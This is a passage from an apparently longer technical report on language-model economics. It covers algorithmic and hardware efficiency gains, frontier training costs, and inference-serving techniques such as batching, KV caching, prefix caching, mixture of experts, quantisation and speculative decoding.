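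The larger of these was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and must store what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses attention to access earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their fitted curves imply that the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, even an early type of Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

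The other change was in how developers divide a training budget between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper explained the 6ND rule, also recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. With ten times the computation, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. Their result is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained.

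The Kaplan and Chinchilla recommendations give similar results for small models, but they diverge as compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla scaling reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP. At the 1.2×10^25 FLOP of the hypothetical model, their formula gives a factor of about 50, because following the Kaplan rule would mean training a model of 7 trillion parameters on only 270 billion tokens.

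Together, the two changes account for about 1,300x of the 3,360x total gain between 2012 and 2023, and all the other innovations contribute the remaining factor of 2.6. The total gain averages 2.1x a year, somewhat below the estimate from the 2024 regression.

The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than the size of that advantage in 2023. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolations to runs tens of thousands of times larger. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better than these did, and nobody knows how closely developers followed the Kaplan rule in practice.

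### Better data and distillation

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models using different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, better data had cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newer collections are much larger and more carefully filtered, in some cases with a separate model that predicts which pages will be useful for training.

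The combined gain is also smaller than the product of the separate gains, which would be 44x. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions gave a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Patel and Han also point out that careful filtering probably matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare, than for large ones, which need as much text as they can get. A low multiplier understates the value of some model research, because techniques that keep large training runs stable save no computation in small ones.

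*Distillation* can save much more. A developer trains a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher). The output can be text or the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that actually came next. DistilBERT, an example in Epoch AI's review, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation.

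That 3% doesn't include training the teacher model. Distillation is very useful for matching an existing capability but much less so for reaching a new one, because someone has to train the better model first. This is one reason to expect catching up to the frontier to be faster than advancing it.

Epoch AI also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10x a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, which seems far too much for two fairly similar designs. Better data, distillation and gains that grow with scale could each explain part of the improvement, though Epoch isn't sure that together they explain all of it. Its best guess for overall progress, including later training stages, is still about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

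### Small developers, and what happens if computation stops growing

If the most important innovations save more computation at larger scales, they favour developers who can afford large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might have produced only about a 20x gain, less than the 32x they attribute to a decade of better hardware.

But 10^16 FLOP costs only about two cents at the prices assumed earlier, and the 1.3×10^22 FLOP at which the estimated gains are in the thousands costs about $23,000. A small company or university group can now afford that, so it already benefits from most of the gains that once required a large budget. It still misses out on any newer methods that only help in runs costing millions of dollars.

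Small developers can also distil larger models. Mertens and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers in just over two years, and almost 8,000-fold when they included smaller developers. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance to the amount of computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if requirements keep falling, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor. Algorithmic gains that depend on scale would slow this for a developer starting from scratch, but not necessarily for one that can distil a larger model.

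Scale dependence matters even more for forecasts in which computation stops growing. Suppose developers make no further improvements to the Transformer but keep training larger ones. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM would continue to rise, by about 63% a year in one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, but it wouldn't rise at all relative to an earlier Transformer of the same design. If part of the historical gain of 3x a year came from larger budgets in this way, that part would disappear once budgets stopped growing. New methods might also become harder to find, since the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

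Some research has estimated progress with computation held fixed. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57x a year is one such estimate, although it covers only public methods, small models and pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score that developers could get on six benchmarks with a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of them, a curve fitted to older models still described the limit for newer ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. Methods may have improved mainly where developers concentrated their efforts, or some of the benchmarks may have been too easy to show further gains.

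If training computation stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow but not stop. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year even though training computation grew little, and considers better data the more likely explanation. A forecast that efficiency would still improve 3x a year with fixed computation seems too optimistic for pretraining, but nobody has a good estimate of how fast the later training stages would improve without more computation.

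### How hardware and algorithmic gains multiply

Better algorithms reduce the FLOP a training run needs, and better chips raise the FLOP a dollar buys, so the gains multiply. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation after a year, and training to the same level takes a third as much computation, that training becomes about 4.5 times cheaper (1.49 × 3). The hypothetical model would then cost $4.7 million instead of $21 million. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says algorithmic progress has the same effect as a larger stock of hardware.

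This works only if the two gains are independent, and some aren't. Short number formats need both a chip that can use them and a training method that can tolerate the rounding errors. If a developer gets the GB300's sixfold speed-up by switching from 16 bits to 4, but has to train on 20% more tokens to make up for the errors, the run costs a fifth as much. Measured in FLOP, however, the new method is less efficient, because it needs 20% more computation.

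FlashAttention, a widely used program for the attention step, works through the text in blocks small enough for a chip's fastest memory, which avoids many slow transfers to and from main memory. As Gundlach and colleagues note, this saves time and energy without reducing the FLOP count, so the gain appears as higher utilisation. Programmers write such code for a particular chip and may have to rewrite it for the next one. An analyst who credits a new chip with its full speed, then counts the code needed to reach that speed as a separate gain, counts the same improvement twice.

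Cheaper chips can also make algorithms look better. They let developers train larger models, and the advantage of a design like the Transformer grows with scale.

### Why a 3x training gain makes tokens only 1.7x cheaper

A threefold saving in training doesn't make the finished model three times cheaper to run. Training takes 6ND operations, while inference takes 2N per token. If a better method shrinks the model and its training data by the same factor, each has to shrink by the square root of 3, which is about 1.73:

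6 × (N ÷ 1.73) × (D ÷ 1.73) = 6ND ÷ 3

2 × (N ÷ 1.73) = 2N ÷ 1.73

The hypothetical model would go from 100 billion active parameters to 58 billion, and from 20 trillion training tokens to 11.5 trillion. Training would cost a third as much, but the hardware cost of a million tokens would only fall from $0.35 to $0.20. With a year of chip progress as well, tokens would be about 2.6 times cheaper and training 4.5 times cheaper. Better ways of serving the model could lower the cost of tokens further.

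Assuming that parameters and training data shrink equally is a reasonable default because Chinchilla scaling changes them in equal proportion, but real innovations can behave differently. A method that only makes better use of data would need a third of the data but just as many parameters, so the computation per token wouldn't fall. A method that achieved the same performance with a third of the parameters and the same data would cut computation per token to a third. The 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues suggests that most past gains came from better use of data, which would put the saving per token below 1.7x, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result. DistilBERT shows a larger gap between training and per-token savings. Its training took about a thirty-third of its teacher's computation, but with 40% fewer parameters it needs only about 1.7 times less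 arithmetic per token.

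## Why frontier training costs rise while repeating an old result gets cheaper

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Training it cost about $43,000, according to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2026). In January 2026, Karpathy spent about $73 to train a model that did slightly better on the same tests. The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

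The $43,000 estimate assumes renting 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at the price of the time, $8 per chip-hour. The new run took 3.04 hours on eight H100s at about $3 per chip-hour. The comparison uses CORE, a combined score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and the new model scored 0.2585, according to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the free program that trained the new model.

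Estimates of the computation used in each run let us split the fall in cost into two parts. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-2 took 1.9×10^21 FLOP, and Karpathy estimates that training the new model took about 4×10^19 FLOP.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | nanochat (January 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 1.9×10^21 | 4×10^19 | 48x less |
| FLOP per dollar | 4.4×10^16 | 5.5×10^17 | 12x more |
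| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590x less |

On these figures, better methods and data cut the computation needed by about 1.7x a year, and the computation a dollar bought grew by about 1.4x a year. These rates are close to Patel and Han's 1.57x for public training methods and Epoch's 1.49x for chips, both from earlier sections.

The split between better methods and cheaper computation is less certain than the total fall in cost. A TPU v3 has about 12% of an H100's performance, so 32 of them could do at most 2.3×10^21 FLOP in 168 hours. Epoch's estimate would require over 80% utilisation, which is implausible. The most likely explanation is that the 32 units were boards of four chips each, which is how Google rented them out. If OpenAI used only 32 chips, at 40% utilisation, methods account for about 23x of the fall and cheaper computation for about 26x.

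Rental prices also include the owner's profit. Epoch estimates that training GPT-2 used only about $4,000 of hardware and energy, although this relies on a guess at what Google's chips cost to make. If an H100 owner's costs are half the rental price, the cost of training GPT-2 would have fallen from $4,000 to about $36, or 110-fold, with cheaper computation accounting for only a little over 2x. Much of the 600-fold fall would then come from the high price of renting Google's chips in 2019.

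Later nanochat runs show the effect of better methods more clearly because they all use the same eight H100s. Using 8-bit numbers and larger batches of text cut training time from 3.04 hours to 2.76 within a week. In March, a better training dataset reduced it to 2.02 hours, or $48. Apidog, a software company, reports a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40.

These figures exclude the cost of the experiments that made the runs so short. Karpathy tests ideas on a smaller model in runs of about five minutes. Each costs roughly $2 on the same machine, so forty tests cost more than the $73 run. The new runs also benefit from seven years of published research that Karpathy didn't have to pay for.

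### The cost of a frontier run

A developer still owns its chips when a training run ends, so the cost of the run shouldn't include their full purchase price. Cottier and colleagues instead add the value the chips lose during the run to the cost of electricity. They assume that a chip's value falls by a factor of 1.38 a year, to 72% of its original price after the first year, because newer chips offer that much more performance per dollar.

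Training the hypothetical model from earlier sections takes 8.3 million H100-hours, or about 950 chip-years. Epoch's 2025 price for an H100 is $26,000. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip price by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network between servers, which gives about $52,000 per chip. Under their formula, each chip-year costs about 32% of the hardware's value when the run starts, so training costs about $16 million on new chips, or $8 million on two-year-old chips. Electricity adds roughly half a million dollars.

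Across the models studied, chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. If chips halved in price but stayed the same speed, a run would therefore cost only about 22% less. A chip twice as fast at the same price could save nearly half, because the run would also need half as many servers and half the networking.

The study's growth rate of 2.4x a year (90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x) is based on 41 models released from 2016 to 2023, each among the top ten in training computation when it came out. Estimating costs from rental prices gave almost the same rate, 2.5x. Extending the trend, Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch's later list puts xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at $500 million. GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023,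 so the highest training cost grew about 3x a year between the two, somewhat faster than the trend.

Epoch AI now says that training costs are growing 3.5x a year. Its other figures give a similar rate. Training computation grows 5x a year and a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49x as much computation each year, so spending has to grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4x a year. This agreement is limited support for the cost figure, because the computation trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023, and Epoch may have derived the cost figure from the other two.

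The higher rate also doesn't prove that cost growth has sped up. The 5x trend follows the top five models rather than the top ten, and Cottier and colleagues' estimate rises to about 3x when they leave out Google's chips, whose prices are the least certain.

Part of the extra spending pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.4x annual growth in cost by 1.4 leaves growth of about 2.4x a year in the value of the hardware a developer uses at once. Epoch argues that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, presumably because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods. It expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027. After that, developers would have to expand their clusters faster or accept slower growth in computation.

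### Why developers spend the savings

In the previous section's example, a year of better chips and threefold better algorithms cut the cost of training the hypothetical model from $21 million to $4.7 million. A developer following Epoch's trend would instead raise the budget to $74 million. That would buy 5.2 times as much computation as a year earlier, equivalent to almost 16 times as much with the old algorithms.

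Developers use more computation for training mainly because larger runs have usually produced better models. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, a tenfold increase in computation improves capability as much as 1.3 years of progress in algorithms and data. But capability rises only with the logarithm of computation, so another gain of the same size requires another tenfold increase. A developer who wants steady improvement from scale alone therefore needs exponentially more computation over time. Budgets grow more slowly than computation only because better chips provide more computation per dollar.

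Competition makes it risky for a developer to stop improving its models. The progress that made GPT-2 cheap to repeat also lets rivals match last year's best model, so its developer can't charge a high price for long. According to Epoch AI, companies with more computation keep an advantage even when others copy them, because followers still spend heavily on experiments and large companies can copy small ones too. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has used its larger supply of computation as a selling point with investors.

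Revenue pays for some of the rising cost of frontier training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. At least $5.9 billion went to computation for training, research and internal use. Serving customers was profitable enough to fund the development of new models, which attract more customers.

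This only works while revenue keeps up. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and the company returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) warned that developers would struggle to raise enough money if investors lost confidence in the returns. Epoch AI is less worried about the near term. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), it concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computation.

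### Would costs have risen faster without better chips?

Better chips have held down the cost of a training run of a given size. Epoch's figures imply that a dollar bought 5.3×10^17 FLOP for GPT-4 and 10^18 for Grok 4. At GPT-4's rate, Grok 4 would have cost about $950 million instead of $500 million.

But this assumes that xAI would have bought the same amount of computation at any price. In 2016, when Google trained its translation system GNMT, a dollar bought about 3.3×10^16 FLOP. Training Grok 4 would have cost about $15 billion at that rate, and xAI would almost certainly have trained a smaller model instead. If developers spend as much as their revenue and investors allow, better chips mostly lead to larger models and have little effect on training costs.

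Better chips may even have raised spending, by making models good enough to attract more money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the wider pattern a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead people to burn more coal. Showing this for training would require knowing how much developers would have spent if chips hadn't improved.

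The timing of chip purchases suggests that other causes raised spending more than cheaper computation did. Epoch finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, even though price-performance barely improved that year. Since 2024, it has grown only about 2.5x a year, although chips became much better value in the second half of that period. If cheaper computation had been the main cause, one would expect sales to grow faster when chips became better value. These figures cover chips for all uses, so they're only indirect evidence about training.

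On a logarithmic scale, better chips explain only about a quarter of the growth in training computation (log 1.49 ÷ log 5). Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. Without better chips, models would probably have been smaller, though costs might have risen somewhat faster or slower.

### What the final run leaves out

All these trends measure the cost of the final training run, which is only a small part of what a developer spends on research computation. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation, of which about $500 million went to final runs. Final runs were also a minority of the spending at Z.ai and MiniMax, whose budgets were $216 million and $141 million, so the pattern isn't limited to the largest developers.

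Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' total spending from the documents the companies published before listing in Hong Kong. They compared each year of spending with the models released up to a quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development some months before release. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

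The shares are based on spending. Final runs would make up a larger share of the total if it were measured in FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently, with jobs failing and machines sitting idle while researchers fix errors.

Distillation can also shift some of the cost to another company. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train MiniMax's own models. If so, part of the cost of those models appears in Anthropic's accounts.

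Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs by counting the people credited on each model's research paper and assuming that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the project and cost $330,000 a year. GPT-3 had 25 contributors and GPT-4 had 284. Hardware costs for all experiments and training also rose, from $4 million to $90 million, so the share spent on staff changed little.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost of inference

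In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate answers before it can learn from them, so part of the training cost is inference. If the hypothetical model generates a trillion tokens and learns from all of them, generation takes 2N of the 8N operations per token, or a quarter of the arithmetic.

Generating the text accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the computation, because chips run less efficiently when a model generates text than when it trains on it. At the prices used earlier and 40% utilisation, training on the trillion tokens costs about $1.0 million. Generating them would cost $0.35 million at the same utilisation, but $1.4 million at 10%, which is more than half the total. At 1%, the lowest figure in Denain and Wu's appendix, it would cost $14 million, two-thirds as much as the original $21 million training run.

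Utilisation can be this low partly because answers differ in length. If the developer waits for every answer before adjusting the model, chips that finish early sit idle. Chips can also sit idle while an agent waits for the results of software tests or web searches.

Developers often have the model try each problem many times and may train it on only some of the answers. If it generates four tokens for every one it is trained on, inference costs $5.6 million at 10% utilisation, and training on the selected tokens still costs $1.0 million. Halving the cost of inference would then cut the total cost of this training stage by over 40%, from $6.6 million to $3.8 million.

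Inference for agents seems to be getting cheaper faster than computation in general. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. If reinforcement learning benefits equally, generating the hypothetical model's four trillion tokens would cost about $3.1 million instead of $5.6 million, even if the price of computation didn't fall. The developer could spend the savings on having the model try more problems or write longer answers.

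## How a model is served, and why shared use makes each copy cheaper

A request begins with a *prompt*, the text that the model will continue. This can be a short question, or everything an agent has read and done so far. The chip processes all the prompt's tokens together in a phase called *prefill*. Each attention layer computes keys and values for every token, which are numbers needed to process later tokens, and the chip keeps them in memory as the *KV cache*. At the end of prefill, the model produces the first token of its answer.

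The model then writes the rest one token at a time, a phase called *decoding*. It runs the newest token through all its layers, uses the cache to relate that token to the earlier ones, adds the token's numbers to the cache and picks the next token. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2* that computation limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decoding. During prefill, a chip reads each parameter from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decoding, it has to read all the parameters to produce a single token. The article comes from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX project, which measures how quickly and cheaply different chips run freely available models.

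### Sharing one pass over the parameters

Suppose the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from earlier sections stores each parameter as an 8-bit number, for a total of 100 GB. It runs on a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second and does 4.5×10^15 8-bit operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Reading all the parameters once takes 12.5 milliseconds (100 GB ÷ 8 TB/s). The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.044 milliseconds (2×10^11 ÷ 4.5×10^15), so with one user, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

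The chip can fill that time by working on many requests at once, known as a *batch*. It reads each parameter once and uses it for the next token of every request. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for short texts:

Time per token = the larger of (parameter bytes ÷ bandwidth) and (requests × operations per token ÷ operations per second)

The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so a pass takes as long as the slower of the two. The two steps take equally long at about 280 requests (12.5 ÷ 0.044). Up to that point, another request adds almost no time to a pass. The break-even point depends only on the chip and the number format, not on the size of the model, because a model twice as large takes twice as long to read and twice as long to compute.

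A B300 rented at $7.19 an hour, the lower of the November rents given earlier, generates 80 tokens a second when it serves one request, at a cost of about $25 per million tokens. When it serves 280 requests at once, each user still gets 80 tokens a second, but the cost falls to about $0.09 per million. With 1,000 requests, a pass takes 44 milliseconds, so each user gets only 22 tokens a second and the cost stays at $0.09. Erdil advises sending the extra requests to another chip.

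### The KV cache fills the memory first

Requests can share the parameters, but each one needs its own KV cache. Suppose the hypothetical model has 80 layers and each stores 2,048 8-bit numbers per token, a plausible figure for ordinary attention. The cache then takes up about 160 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 GB for a request of 10,000 tokens. On a chip with 288 GB of memory, the parameters leave 188 GB for caches, enough for 117 such requests.

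The chip also has to read every request's cache in each pass, and this takes longer as the batch grows:

| Requests of 10,000 tokens | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 ms | 79 | 79 | $25 |
| 20 | 16.5 ms | 61 | 1,210 | $1.65 |
| 117 | 35.9 ms | 28 | 3,260 | $0.61 |

The cheapest option in the table costs almost seven times the $0.09 calculated without caches, although sharing still cuts the cost of a single request about 40-fold.

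Agents use far more memory than this. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces a benchmark that replays 393 coding sessions recorded at SemiAnalysis, with artificial tokens in place of the original text. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. At that length, the hypothetical model needs nearly 23 GB of cache per request, so only eight requests fit on the chip, and written tokens cost about $9 per million. *Agentic Workloads for Inference Evaluation* (Georgia Tech Systems for AI Lab, 2026) warns that testing a system with short chats can mislead an operator about how many chips the system needs.

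Quilici and colleagues measured this limit on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a freely available Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. With 384 agent sessions running, a B300 system could cache about 43 million tokens in its chips' memory, and it read 91% of its input from that cache. A B200 system could cache only 22 million tokens and read 73% of its input from the cache, even though it ran only 196 sessions. A B300 has only 50% more memory than a B200, but the parameters take up the same space on both, so almost twice as much is left for the cache.

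### Why faster output costs more

An operator can speed up each user's output by putting fewer requests in a batch. In the table above, cutting the batch from 117 requests to 20 roughly doubles the speed per user, but each token costs 2.7 times as much because each read of the parameters serves fewer requests.

Tests on real chips show the same pattern. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on B300*, one chip processed 15,815 tokens a second, counting input and output, when each user received 50 tokens a second. The highest throughput in any configuration was 97,865 tokens a second, about six times as much. At the 50-token speed, a million tokens cost only $0.04, partly because eight out of nine were input tokens, which are cheaper to process.

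Output faster than about 80 tokens a second requires splitting the hypothetical model across several chips, so that each reads only part of it. The chips then have to exchange partial results in every layer. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer and about a microsecond for each message between neighbouring chips. Adding chips reduces how much each one has to read but increases the number of messages, so beyond some number of chips, adding more makes the output slower.

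For the hypothetical model with short texts, Erdil's formula puts that number at about 12 chips. Each user would get around 380 tokens a second, nearly five times the single-chip speed, at about 2.5 times the lowest possible cost per token. The formula is crude, but Erdil found that it matched the speeds and prices of companies serving Llama 3 to within a factor of two. It assumes full batches, which are harder to achieve with long texts.

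Anthropic sells a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 that runs about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues attribute the higher price to smaller batches and think special hardware isn't needed to explain it. But the price also includes whatever margin Anthropic chooses, so it's an upper limit on the extra cost of running the model.

### Reusing text the model has already read

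An agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step, with the latest result added at the end. With *prefix caching*, a server that still has the cache from the previous step processes only the new part. This works only for text that matches from the beginning, because each token's cached values depend on all the tokens before it.

Processing 142,000 input tokens would take the hypothetical model 6.3 seconds at the chip's full speed, before counting attention. The vLLM team (2026), which develops a free program for serving language models, reports that over 96% of the input in AgentX can come from the cache. The remaining tokens would take about a quarter of a second. The arithmetic for 444 output tokens takes only 0.02 seconds, so an agent system without prefix caching would use nearly all its computation to reprocess old text.

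The server has to keep the cache somewhere while an agent runs a program or searches for a file. Half of these pauses in AgentX last less than four seconds, but about a tenth last more than a minute. When the chip's memory is full, the server can move caches to its ordinary memory and load them back later. Quilici and colleagues report that reloading a 32,000-token prefix took 0.32 seconds in one system, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds. For DeepSeek V4, moving caches this way raised output by 82% compared with recomputing whatever no longer fitted.

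Prefix caching saves even more when many copies work on the same material. Suppose 50 copies of the hypothetical model review the same 100,000 tokens of software, and each adds 2,000 tokens of its own. With separate caches, the copies need over 800 GB of memory, and reading the software 50 times takes almost four minutes of computation. If they share one cache of the software, they need about 32 GB, and reading it once takes 4.4 seconds. The other techniques in this section save roughly as much when the copies work on unrelated tasks.

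Copies can share a cache only if the common text comes first and their individual instructions come after it. In AgentX, 44% of sessions include at least one subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task. A subagent can use the main agent's cache if it continues from the main agent's text, but not if it starts with fresh instructions.

Requests also have to reach a chip that holds the right cache. In one test of the model MiniMax M3, four groups of chips each kept their own cache, and requests often went to the wrong group, so only 29% of the input came from the cache when 96% could have. The vLLM team tried several ways of spreading sessions evenly over chips, and all of them did worse than keeping each session where it was.

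### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 49 billion of its parameters, about a thirtieth of the total, for each token, which reduces the arithmetic in proportion. For a single request, the chips also read only the chosen experts. But different tokens use different experts, so in a large batch the chips read nearly all of them.

A mixture-of-experts model needs more requests to keep the arithmetic units busy because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the chips read every parameter in each pass but use only a thirtieth of them per token, the number of requests needed rises from 280 to about 9,000. A company with many users can therefore serve such a model much more cheaply than a company with few.

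Operators can also spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Patel and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, which has about 670 billion parameters. If 32 chips share one copy of the model, each chip reads about 21 billion parameters per pass, compared with about 84 billion if each group of eight chips held its own copy.

Sending tokens between chips requires fast connections. Nvidia's GB200 system links 72 chips at 7 to 10 times the speed of the network between ordinary eight-chip servers. When each user received 60 tokens a second, each of its chips produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens a second, the GB200 had almost no advantage, because batches were small enough for eight chips to handle.

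### Shorter numbers and guessed tokens

*Quantisation* stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 would shrink the hypothetical model from 100 GB to about 50 GB, halve the time needed to read it and free about 50 GB for caches. Patel and colleagues found that a GB300 had up to 65 times an H100's throughput on DeepSeek R1 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit ones. The shorter format seems to have made throughput about 1.5 times higher, though both figures are best cases. The 4-bit version scored very slightly lower on a set of school maths problems, but these are easy, and the loss could be larger on harder work.

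*Speculative decoding* uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle while data arrives from memory. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. In a related method called multi-token prediction, extra parts of the large model make the predictions, so the operator doesn't need a second model.

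Suppose the hypothetical model checks four tokens in each pass and keeps three on average. With one user, it writes about 240 tokens a second instead of 80. With 280 short requests, the arithmetic units have no spare time, so checking four tokens per request takes 50 milliseconds. This is almost 17 milliseconds per accepted token, compared with 12.5 milliseconds without guessing. With the 117 longer requests in the table, the checks take only 21 milliseconds, which fits within the 36 milliseconds the chip spends reading memory. Caches keep real batches small, so the chip often has enough spare arithmetic capacity for guessing.

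Patel and colleagues found that multi-token prediction cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, with no significant loss of accuracy. This 4.4-fold saving is larger than one would expect from guessing a few tokens ahead alone. If the researchers compared costs at the same speed per user, the faster output probably also allowed larger batches. The gain from multi-token prediction is usually smaller with large batches and for mixture-of-experts models, where checking several tokens means reading more experts' weights.

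### Separate machines for reading and writing

A long prompt can delay every other request on the same chip. Reading 32,000 tokens takes the hypothetical model at least 1.4 seconds, during which the other requests could each have received about 40 tokens at the table's slowest speed. Large operators therefore often run prefill on one group of chips and decoding on another, and send the finished cache from the first group to the second. This lets them choose the best settings and number of chips for each job.

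On Nvidia's chips, Patel and colleagues found that this separation produced more tokens per chip at almost all speeds. In the AgentX tests, AMD's MI355X gained only slightly at high throughput and did worse when users needed fast answers. Moving the cache can take more time than the separation saves. In one Nvidia system, the slowest 1% of transfers took over 26 seconds because the software split each cache into thousands of small pieces. Combining the pieces cut that time to about an eighth of a second.

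A cheaper alternative is for the server to read long prompts a little at a time and continue writing for other users in between. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s, limiting each request to 512 new tokens per pass raised total throughput by up to 93%, according to vLLM. The user with the long prompt waits longer for the first word of the answer.

### Smaller caches

Newer models save memory by changing how attention works. *Compressed attention* stores a shorter summary of each token, or one summary of several tokens, instead of the full set of numbers for each. *Sparse attention* quickly searches for the earlier tokens that seem most relevant and reads only those, which saves bandwidth. Some models also have layers that use only the most recent tokens, or layers that keep one summary of fixed size however long the text gets.

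DeepSeek V4 combines several of these methods. The eight-chip B300 system that held 43 million tokens has about 2,300 GB of memory, so each token took up at most 54 kilobytes. That is about a third of what the hypothetical model needs, although DeepSeek V4 Pro has 16 times as many parameters. Because one of the models is hypothetical, the comparison gives only a rough idea of the saving.

These methods can make it harder to reuse a cache. To continue from an earlier point in a text, a server needs the recent tokens or the fixed-size summary exactly as they were at that point, and saving them after every token would take too much space. For this reason, AMD's serving software at first threw away over 90% of the matches it found. After engineers made it save the missing data at useful points, the share of input it could reuse rose from 5.6% to 96%.

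### Why measured hardware gains exceed the specifications

In the AgentX test, the B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Epoch AI calculated only a 2.33-fold gain from the specifications of the GB300, a chip of the same generation. The test used sessions of up to about 256,000 tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* explains that the B300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit ones, and says the result isn't a controlled comparison of the chips themselves.

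The number formats explain part of the difference. A B300 using 4-bit numbers does about 7.5 times as many operations a second as an H100 using 8-bit numbers, and reads about 4.7 times as many parameters. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a B300 costs a large cloud company $2.26 an hour, compared with $1.17 for an H100. Per dollar, the B300 therefore does about 2.4 times as much work when memory is the limit, and about 3.9 times as much when arithmetic is.

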